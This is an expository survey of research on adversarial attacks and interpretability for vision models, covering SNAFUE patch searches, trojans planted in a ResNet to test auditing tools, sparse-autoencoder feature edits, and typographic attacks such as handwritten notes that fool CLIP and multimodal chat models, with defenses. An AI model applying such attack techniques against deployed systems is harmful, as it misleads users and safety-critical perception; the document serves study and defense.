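2. Run these ten patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the network. For each one, record the activations of the last layer before the logits. This list of numbers is the picture's embedding.
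3. Compare each natural picture with each patch by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.
4. Drop any picture for which the network already ranks "printer" among its ten likeliest labels. Of the rest, take the 300 that are most similar to any of the patches.
5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of photocopiers at random places, and keep the ten that raise the confidence in "printer" most.

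For this pair, the search found pictures of cats.

Pasting every natural picture into all 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million runs of the network for each pair of labels. Screening only 300 pictures takes 15,000 runs. Training the patches is the slowest part, at about 61,000 runs. The natural pictures need to be embedded only once for all pairs.

The ten patches share some activations and differ in others, and the shared ones are more likely to explain why the patches work. SNAFUE therefore multiplies activation j in the patches' embeddings by

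$$w_j=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

where μ<sub>j</sub> is the activation's mean over the ten patches and σ<sub>j</sub> is its standard deviation. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. One with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 gets zero. The method also multiplies each patch's whole embedding by a number that reflects how well the patch fools the network. As the paper describes it, this second weighting should do almost nothing, because cosine similarity ignores length. It only removes the weakest patch, whose weight is zero.

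A patch's success rate is the percentage of photographs that the network gives the target label with the patch, minus the percentage without it. If the network labels 30 of 50 photographs of photocopiers "printer" with the patch and 2 without it, the success rate is 60% − 4% = 56%. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 photographs per label, and the search used all of them to choose the ten best pictures, so the rates measured on those same photographs are somewhat too high.

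### Strange objects and real pieces of the target

SNAFUE reproduced all nine known ImageNet copy/paste attacks, including the three from the atlas. Casper and colleagues then ran it on 5,000 pairs of labels, matching each of the 1,000 labels with the five wrong labels that got the most confidence on ordinary photographs of that class. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated labels, with ten kinds of clothing as the sources and ten traffic objects as the targets.

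| Pairs of labels | Patches | Share of patches with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Easily confused | 50,000 natural pictures from SNAFUE | 6.9% |
| Easily confused | Pieces cut from photographs of the target | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic objects | 1,000 natural pictures from SNAFUE | 0.1% |

The most informative result is the 10.4% for the control patches, which the researchers cut from the centre of real photographs of the target class and screened as strictly as the others. Pasting part of a printer onto a photocopier puts a printer in the picture, so "printer" becomes a defensible answer. Yet only about one in ten of these patches produced the target label half the time, and pictures that the network did not itself classify as the target succeeded two-thirds as often.

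This makes the individual attacks more surprising, because a picture of something else can influence the label nearly as much as a piece of the real thing. But it makes the overall vulnerability less surprising, since the network already confuses these pairs, each patch covers about 15% of the photograph, and the search kept only the best ten of 300 pictures. Some of the pictures are also unsurprising. To make the network label a hippopotamus an "Indian elephant", SNAFUE found pictures of African elephants, which the filter in step 4 had failed to remove.

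Screening 300 randomly chosen natural pictures would be a useful further control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 6.9% comes from the embeddings and how much from trying 300 pictures and keeping the best.

Casper and colleagues also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one picture fooled the network on at least one photograph. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each pair had ten pictures and 50 photographs, or 500 combinations. If each combination had an independent 1% chance of fooling the network, more than 99% of pairs would have at least one success. It is more informative that 963 pairs had a picture with a success rate of at least 50%.

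The clothing test came from a practical worry, that a car's vision system might miss a pedestrian because of an unusual combination of ordinary things. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one natural picture in 1,000 did. Perhaps the search missed better pictures, or perhaps hardly any exist. The toy version of the whale photograph suggests one reason why they might be rare: when the target label starts far behind, the pasted object's own label overtakes it. (A car that mistakes a pedestrian for anything else is dangerous, though, and this test counted only one chosen mistake at a time.)

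### Two kinds of mistake

Casper and colleagues sort the confusions into the same two kinds as the noodle and baseball examples. Some seem to come from the training photographs. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope makes the network label it "carton", presumably because people often photograph cats sitting in boxes. Adding a young child changes the label "bicycle-built-for-two" to "tricycle".

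Other confusions seem to come from merged representations, like the multi-use features in the atlas. The model outputs "killer whale" for black and white birds, "spatula" for parallel lines, and "fiddler crab" for red or orange cars, combinations that few people would have thought to try.

The sorting is by eye, but part of it would be easy to check against the training photographs. If cats appear in many photographs of cartons and few of envelopes, dataset bias is a good explanation. If they don't, the cat may instead share some visual feature with a carton.

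Some results have no clear explanation. The pictures that change a redbone's label to "vizsla" (both are dog breeds) contain brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which could matter. For damselflies and dragonflies, the ten pictures have no obvious common theme.

A person therefore still has to name the pattern in SNAFUE's results. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step by using BLIP to caption the pictures and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. But the summaries left out the colours of the black and white birds and of the red and orange cars, whose colour is probably what makes them resemble a crab. For the parallel lines, ChatGPT found no common theme. A person did clearly better than these models, which are now several years old.

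### Planting flaws to see who finds them

The killer whale example has no known correct explanation to check against. To test whether such tools lead people to the right explanation, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted flaws whose causes they knew. These flaws, called trojans, are associations deliberately trained into a network so that a trigger produces a chosen wrong label.

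The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after altering a small fraction of the training data, and gave it 12 trojans of three types:

- Four patch trojans respond to a small pasted picture. A smiley emoji on any photograph produces "bullfrog".
- Four style trojans respond to a texture applied to the whole image. Elephant skin produces "ice cream".
- Four natural-feature trojans respond to an object that is really in the photograph. A fork produces "cicada".

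The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural objects on 31% to 43%. The network's ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The team then used nine tools to generate pictures of what might trigger each wrong label. They showed ten pictures per trojan to people who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. There were 1,000 participants, with 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. Guessing would give 12.5%. These are the average shares of people who picked the right trigger:

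| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, built to reconstruct small triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization of hidden units, using waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization of the label, using waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization of hidden units, using a pattern network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualization of the label, using a pattern network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
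| Patches optimised pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level patches, made one at a time | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level patches from a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

During optimisation, the "waves" method builds the picture by adding up waves of different frequencies, while the "pattern network" method trains a small network to draw it.

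The tools that searched for adversarial features did well on natural objects, which are the closest of the three types to a pasted baseball. None of them did well on styles. The pictures from all nine tools together led only 8% of people to the right style, which is worse than guessing, so they probably misled people. SNAFUE did surprisingly badly on patches, given that the real triggers may have been in its collection of candidate pictures. The 2022 paper lists four trojan triggers in that collection.

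Each tool's results also varied widely between objects. For the fork, 98% of people got the right answer using the feature-level patches made one at a time, but only 1% did using those from the retrained generator. For the doughnut, the retrained generator did better, by 86% to 61%. Somebody auditing a real network wouldn't know which tool to trust. Using all nine together raised the best average only from 47% to 49%, which is within the margin of error.

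Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the answer. The test photographs already contained the trigger, which gave the tools a big advantage, but most still had trouble locating it better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently did better.

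*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that followed. One entry, a modified version of the retrained generator, beat the 49% record. Entrants also had to find four secret triggers, using any method. These were a spoon (which produced the label "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag").

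The modified generator and TextCAVs both found all four triggers. TextCAVs needs no pictures of the trigger. It learns to translate CLIP's representation of a phrase into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how fast a label's logit rises as the activations move in that direction. SNAFUE found only the spoon. It led its user to guess a barrel for the label "drum" and boxing gloves for "punching bag". Both guesses were wrong in the contest, but they could well be real associations that the network learned without anyone planting them.

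Both of the perfect entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This is a sensible way to find sabotage, but it would miss the confusion between baseballs and sharks, which a clean network has too. The survey scores probably overstate how well the tools would work for ordinary debugging, because the participants had the right answer in front of them and planted associations tend to be unusually strong. With only 12 trojans, the ranking of the best few tools could easily change.

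### Finding and testing features with sparse autoencoders

All these tools start from a wrong label and look for pictures that cause it. Another approach starts by identifying the features inside the network. Single neurons work poorly as features because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find cleaner features by rewriting a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.

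Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one on CLIP, the model that learns from images and captions. Their autoencoder turns a vector of 768 activations, x, into 24,576 feature values, f(x), and then tries to rebuild x from them:

$$f(x)=\max\left(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

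Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, so the autoencoder learns to represent each part of an image with few features. People guess what a feature means by looking at the image regions where its value is highest.

The advantage over an activation atlas is that researchers can also change a feature and see what happens. They encode the activations, edit one feature value, decode the result and pass it to the rest of the model. The reconstruction is never perfect, so they add back whatever it originally missed. Switching off feature k then amounts to

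$$x'=x-f_k(x)\,d_k$$

where d<sub>k</sub> is the column of W<sub>dec</sub> that belongs to the feature. Everything else in the activations stays as it was.

Stevens and colleagues used this on a photograph of a blue jay. When they reduced an autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to blue feathers, the classifier's answer changed to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue plumage. In a second test, they used DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, to label every region of a scene. Switching off a "sand" feature changed the label of the sandy regions to ground or water and left the other labels nearly unchanged.

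These edits test the proposed explanation far more directly than pasting in an object, which also adds the object's outline, colours and background. For the doctored whale photograph, researchers could look for a feature in the model that responds to both stitching and teeth, switch it off, and see whether the label returns to "grey whale".

The evidence from Stevens and colleagues consists mostly of individual examples. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests more systematically whether the features an autoencoder learns match objects that people have labelled in photographs, when those labels aren't used in training. The features matched better than those of three older methods on almost every measure.

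Features are still easy to misname. Transformers such as CLIP mix information from the whole image, so a feature can be active in one place because of something in another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations back to the image regions that caused them. One feature, which they named "despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation, and only when they appeared together with a frowning face.

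They checked the traced regions by starting with a blank image and adding pieces of the photograph. Adding the regions that the tracing ranked highest restored the feature faster than adding those where the feature was most active. They judged that about 14 of the first 100 features in a late layer were active in places that did not match their causes. If pills cause a feature that is active on the floor, someone who looked only at where it was active would paste in a floor instead of pills and wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect.

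Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead let people name the features in advance. In *Concept-SAE*, they trained part of an autoencoder to predict whether concepts such as "beard" are present and where. They then tested whether these predictions become less certain on images attacked with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random clean one. AUC ranged from 0.869 to 0.974 across two models and two datasets, compared with 0.828 to 0.901 for the best of six older detectors.

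Uncertainty is a fairly crude signal of an attack, however. In the ResNet-18 layer used for detection on ImageNet, it averaged 0.185 for clean images, 0.186 for attacked ones and 0.191 for images the network got wrong without any attack. A detector based on it would presumably flag ordinary errors at least as readily as attacks. *FailSAE* (2026) addresses this by training the features themselves to separate four cases: correct answers, ordinary errors, errors on unfamiliar kinds of images, and errors caused by an attack.

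### Letting language models run the experiments

Stevens and colleagues concede that finding useful features still takes manual exploration. Newer methods use language models for more of this work. The models can propose an explanation in words, have a picture made to test it, and revise the explanation if the result contradicts it.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called SAIA, built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It needs only the vision model's scores, not its weights. The agent writes short programs that generate images, edit them and record the scores. To test whether a suit detector gives higher scores to suits of a certain colour, for example, it can recolour a suit and compare the scores.

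Once the agent has an explanation, a separate copy of the language model writes two sets of image descriptions, one that should produce high scores and one that should produce low scores, and an image generator draws them. If the scores don't differ enough, the agent gets the results back and starts again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings, but the test images showed that a child playing with the bear mattered more.

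Most runs stopped after two to four rounds, and the explanations generally predicted the scores better with each round. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models, each deliberately built with one of 18 types of dependency, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the bird isn't on a beach. The agent consistently did better than versions that couldn't revise their conclusions. Its answers could be checked because the dependencies were known, but an ordinary network has many overlapping dependencies.

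The agent also found that two widely used models rely on background cues. CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding is more worrying than anything in the clothing test, because pedestrians often cross elsewhere and the detector could miss them without anyone attacking the car.

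PEEL, a method from *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), compares photographs that a network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it gets right most confidently. One model captions both groups, and a language model uses the differences to form hypotheses about which contextual cues affect the network's answer. An image editor then adds or removes the suspected cue, and another model checks that the main object is still there.

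PEEL tests a hypothesis by measuring how far the edit moves the logits and comparing this with the effect of a placebo edit of the same kind, such as swapping in another background of the same type. The placebo matters because any large edit tends to move the logits of photographs that the network was very sure about. SNAFUE lacks this sort of control.

PEEL then retrains the network on the edited images so that it stops using the cue. Given a list of the exact edits that each benchmark's designers had used, the language model picked the right ones. On two benchmarks, Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the retrained networks beat methods that need to know which training photographs contain the misleading cue. When PEEL generated the edits itself, it still outperformed ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but by less than it did with the exact edits.

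Even a correct repair can cause new errors. In a simplified linear model, Alavi shows that the network's answer depends on the strength of the real evidence, plus the cues that agree with the right label, minus those that don't. Suppose the real evidence counts for 2, the background for 3 and a nearby object for 1.5. With a misleading background and a helpful object, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, which is positive, so the answer is right. If training removes the network's reliance on the object, the total falls to −1 and the answer is wrong. The worst case, in which both cues mislead, still improves from −2.5 to −1. Someone who repairs a network one cue at a time should therefore expect new errors on some photographs along the way.

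Generated edits can also accidentally change the main object while the training label stays the same. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, one bad edit among 1,000 training examples reduced accuracy on the hardest group to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights made training more tolerant of such errors, and Alavi recommends checking a sample of the edits before training.

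## Written words that override the picture

The baseball and the traffic light changed a model's answer because of how they look. A handwritten word can change it because of what the word means, if the model has learned to read. CLIP learned to read while training on images and their captions, so a word written in pen on a piece of paper can fool it.

### How captions make a classifier

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that turns text into an embedding of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption, and lowers it between that picture and the other captions in the batch.

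To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of an apple", and CLIP compares the embeddings. The confidences are

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s\cos(u,v_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos(u,v_j)}}$$

where u is the picture's embedding, v<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of caption i, and s is a constant. Suppose s is 100 and the similarities are 0.27 for "apple" and 0.24 for "iPod". CLIP then gives "apple" 95% confidence. If a change to the picture moves the similarities to 0.25 and 0.29, it gives "iPod" 98%.

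The user can change the list of labels at any time without retraining anything, which is why researchers call this zero-shot classification. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, explain how it works inside the model. If we ignore where things are in the picture, a caption's logit is roughly

$$\text{logit}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

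Here x<sub>img</sub> lists the activations of neurons near the end of the vision network, x<sub>text</sub> is the caption's embedding, and W is a fixed table of weights. For any caption, W x<sub>text</sub> contains one weight per neuron, so the caption supplies the weights of a linear classifier. If a neuron responds both to spiders and to the written word "spider", either one counts as evidence for the same captions.

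### Neurons for a thing, its drawing and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists reported a cell in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP. They mainly studied a medium-sized version with a convolutional vision network. For each neuron, they examined feature visualizations, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as images.

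One neuron responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the word "spider". By comparison, written words and drawings of faces barely activate a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to faces.

A neuron's strongest responses can be misleading, so the team also studied weaker ones. They collected about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Of the images that raised the neuron's activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it less. The neuron seems to respond to a topic centred on Trump.

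Training on captions naturally produces such neurons. The caption "spider" could fit a photograph of a spider, a comic or a book cover with the word on it, so the vision network benefits from treating all three alike.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

Because these neurons respond so strongly to text, Goh and colleagues expected that a handwritten label could change CLIP's answer. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had also noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attack once the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The team attached handwritten notes with wrong names to household objects. CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an "iPod" when it had a note reading "iPod" on it. Gizmodo reported that CLIP gave this answer a higher confidence score than it had given the right one.

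To measure how often such typographic attacks work, the team added text to ImageNet photographs by computer, always in the same eight places. One photograph of a chihuahua went from 17.5% confidence in "Chihuahua" to 83.7% in "pizza". These are some of the results on 1,000 photographs:

| Text added | Intended wrong label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
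| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks had a 97% success rate. Goh and colleagues found "shark" by trying short label names, but they found the other three by searching for neurons that were sensitive to text. The piggy bank neuron, for example, also responded to "price" and "cheap". "Meow" and "$$$" are the most informative cases because neither is the name of the label it produces. But the team selected attacks that worked, so these rates don't show how often a randomly chosen word would succeed.

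This test used a linear classifier trained on the activations of CLIP's vision network, without any captions, so the vision network alone is enough for the attack to work. The classifier labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the team added any text.

The baseball attack depends on a multi-use feature, a detector that two things share because they look alike. A spider and the word "spider" look nothing alike, but they share a neuron because they represent the same concept. This makes typographic attacks much easier to plan, since an attacker can just try writing the target label. However, these attacks work only on models that have learned to recognize written words.

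Some CLIP neurons seem to respond both to words that look alike and to what those words mean. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

The two kinds of sharing also differ in whether fixing them would remove a useful ability. A network can learn to tell stitching from gums without losing anything useful, but if it stops connecting the word "spider" with spiders, it can no longer use a label on a jar or the title of a book.

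### How later models fare

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest set of real typographic attacks. Nine people photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock with the word "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs, with 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. The team made two edited copies of each photograph, one with the word painted over in the colour of the note and one with the word put back in a computer font.

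Every model had to choose between the object and the attack word, so guessing would give 50%. The CLIP-type models compared embeddings, and the chat models answered a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Word painted over | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
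| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

OpenAI's original CLIP models chose the word more often than the object. Across all 99 CLIP-type models, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and the computer font by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are a good substitute for real ones, which is broadly right. For the CLIP-type models that did well on the clean photographs, the handwritten and computer-font versions had the same outcome on about 85% of images. When the outcomes differed, the computer font was nearly always the version that fooled the model,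 so synthetic tests are somewhat harsher.

Among the CLIP-type models, training data affected the scores, but model size made no clear difference. The same ViT-B/16 network scored from 68.4% to 91.8% on the handwritten notes, depending on the dataset it was trained on. With one dataset it scored 88.7%, but only 71.2% when the dataset was filtered to keep pictures that OpenAI's CLIP matched well with their captions. Perhaps the filter favoured pictures with their captions printed on them. Networks that divide the picture into smaller patches also tended to do worse, possibly because they can make out the letters better.

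All the LLaVA chat models process images with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the weakest encoder in the table on handwritten notes, yet the version with the largest language model scored 84.9%. Larger language models also did better on tests of reading, so they didn't resist the notes by ignoring text. When the team gave a chat model a more robust vision encoder and changed nothing else, its robustness did not clearly improve and its overall performance fell.

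The strongest models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and a sticky note is a simple attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, describes SceneTAP, which is more elaborate. The attack uses a language model to plan text that fits naturally into the scene and to place it where it is most likely to mislead. SceneTAP fooled leading models even with physical text.

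### Switching off the parts that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) made CLIP less susceptible to written words without retraining it. They worked on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and add one extra item, the class token. Units called attention heads copy information from the patches to the class token, whose final state becomes the picture's embedding.

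The team first located the written word in the network. They trained simple classifiers on the class token at each layer, some to predict the object and others to predict the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then looked for the heads responsible:

1. Add text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, measure what share of the class token's attention to the patches falls on the text.
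2. Starting with the highest share, switch off one head at a time. Keep it off if accuracy on images with misleading text improves.
3. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

This switched off only 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the next size up. To check that these heads carry the text, the team varied how much the heads attended to the patches. The attacks grew stronger with more attention and weaker with less.

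On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with real notes, the repair raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs changed by less than one point, although one model lost 1.7 points at identifying types of aircraft. The repair mainly harmed reading, lowering the models' scores by 8 to 30 points on a test of recognising words in pictures.

Hufe and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, which used a text detector to find writing and then blurred it. On ImageNet photographs with misleading text, this beat the repair for all five models, by 79.6% to 68.8% in one case, and it hardly affected ordinary images. Blurring requires extra processing for every picture and reveals nothing about the network, but somebody who only wants protection should probably try it first. The test used text in a computer font, though, and a detector might miss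 some handwriting.

Choosing the heads in this way requires labelled photographs. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, avoid the need for labels by using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns separate features for each head. For each feature, they collect the images that activate it and calculate how similar those images are on average. Images that activate a "Siamese cat" feature look alike, while images that activate a text feature may have only a word in common. They then suppress the heads whose features have unusually low similarity.

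They also tested an adaptive version, which suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. These are average accuracies over five CLIP models:

| Repair | Ordinary images | RTA-100 (1,000 photos) | Disentangling (180 photos) | PAINT (110 photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
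| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Similarity method, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Similarity method, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The adaptive version protects less but barely lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On the largest model, it reduced the loss from 2.9 points to 0.4. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because a single photograph in PAINT can change a score by almost a full point, and Dyslexify reports higher scores using more data.

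Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to beat their repair. They argue that such tests aren't feasible because typographic attacks can't use gradients. Their argument is unconvincing, since an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep the most effective, much as Square Attack does with pixels.

They also point out that many chat models use the patches directly as well as the class token, so text could still mislead them after the repair. More encouragingly, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that suppressing the text-carrying parts of the vision encoders in several chat models substantially improved their answers to questions about images with misleading text.

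### When reading is the right answer

Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, objected to calling CLIP's labeling of the apple an elementary mistake, because CLIP may well represent both the apple and the note but has to complete a caption with a single label. Shah later reported that better-worded captions greatly reduce the problem.

The Defense-Prefix repair supports this. It adds a learned piece of text to the captions and doesn't change the vision network. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports that the repair raised accuracy on real attacks from 46.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. If changing only the captions can recover the object, the picture's embedding must still contain information about it. But captions can't be the whole explanation, because the 1,000-photograph test worked without them.

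Trusting the text in web pictures is often sensible because people mostly label things truthfully. Suppose an object's shape makes "apple" 20 times as likely as "iPod", but the word "iPod" appears 200 times as often in web pictures of iPods as in web pictures of apples. If the two clues are independent, "iPod" is ten times as likely. This reasoning fails when somebody attaches a false label on purpose. In Fort's *Pixels still beat text*, adding the correct class name to every CIFAR-10 picture raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, although faint pixel changes could still override the added name.

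Whether a model should read text in an image therefore depends on the task. A word written beside a mole doesn't show whether the mole is cancerous. When Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to one set of skin images, the accuracy of a CLIP-based medical model fell from 84.1% to 62.1%, and their repair brought it back to 81.4%. Switching off reading is clearly right for skin images, but not for a model that has to recognise road signs or medicine bottles.

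A more flexible solution is to let the user choose what the model focuses on. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a vision encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. If a photograph of one object has the name of another written on it, the encoder can represent either the object or the text, depending on the instruction.

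Chat models can take instructions too, but they don't always combine text and pictures well. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested newer models on pictures of abnormal scenes, with and without accompanying text. Adding a true description lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.6% to 29.3%.

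## Cues that predict the label but mean little to people

A handwritten "iPod" misleads CLIP because the words in a picture usually indicate what it shows. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that faint computed perturbations work in much the same way, by altering patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will learn such a pattern as readily as ears or a tail if the pattern predicts "cat" equally well.

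Many researchers had instead attributed adversarial images to flaws in the model, such as overfitting to a limited training set. If such flaws were the only cause, better training might remove the problem without removing anything useful from the model.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two labels, where y is 1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

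$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

This means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and inf gives the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

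In an invented example, each image is two numbers, and an attacker can change either by up to 0.2. Both numbers follow a bell curve around their class averages.

| | Bold outline | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the two classes | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy using this number alone | 84% | 98% |
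| Accuracy under attack | 79% | 2% |

The faint pattern predicts the label better until someone attacks the image. The most accurate classifier uses both numbers but gives the faint one 40 times as much weight because it varies so little within a class. It gets 98.7% of ordinary images right but only 7.6% of attacked ones, even though nothing went wrong in its training. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a similar case mathematically and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the changes that matter for the label and the changes that count as large under the attacker's budget.

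### Learning from the wrong labels

To find out whether real perturbations contain useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a new label for each training image, and use PGD to perturb the image until the network gives that label. The ℓ2 limit was 0.5, less than a third of the size of an 8/255 change to every value.
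3. Relabel the image with the new label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The researchers chose the new labels in two ways. In the random-label set, each image got one of the ten labels at random. In the shifted-label set, each class took the next label in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer was labeled "dog". They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

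| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the shifted-label experiment, every training picture labelled "cat" shows a bird, so a person who learned the labels from those pictures would call birds cats and get every test picture wrong. The network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never seen a real cat labelled "cat". Only the perturbations connected the label with real cats, so they must have contained something that photographs of cats also contain. If they had only exploited a defect in the original network, the new network would have learned nothing about cats from them.

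The new network could also have learned the visible association, in which birds are labeled "cat". When Ilyas and colleagues scored it by the shifted labels, it got only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the obvious ones. The network trained on shifted labels also scored 44% on a separately collected set of test images, so the result is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of the standard test set.

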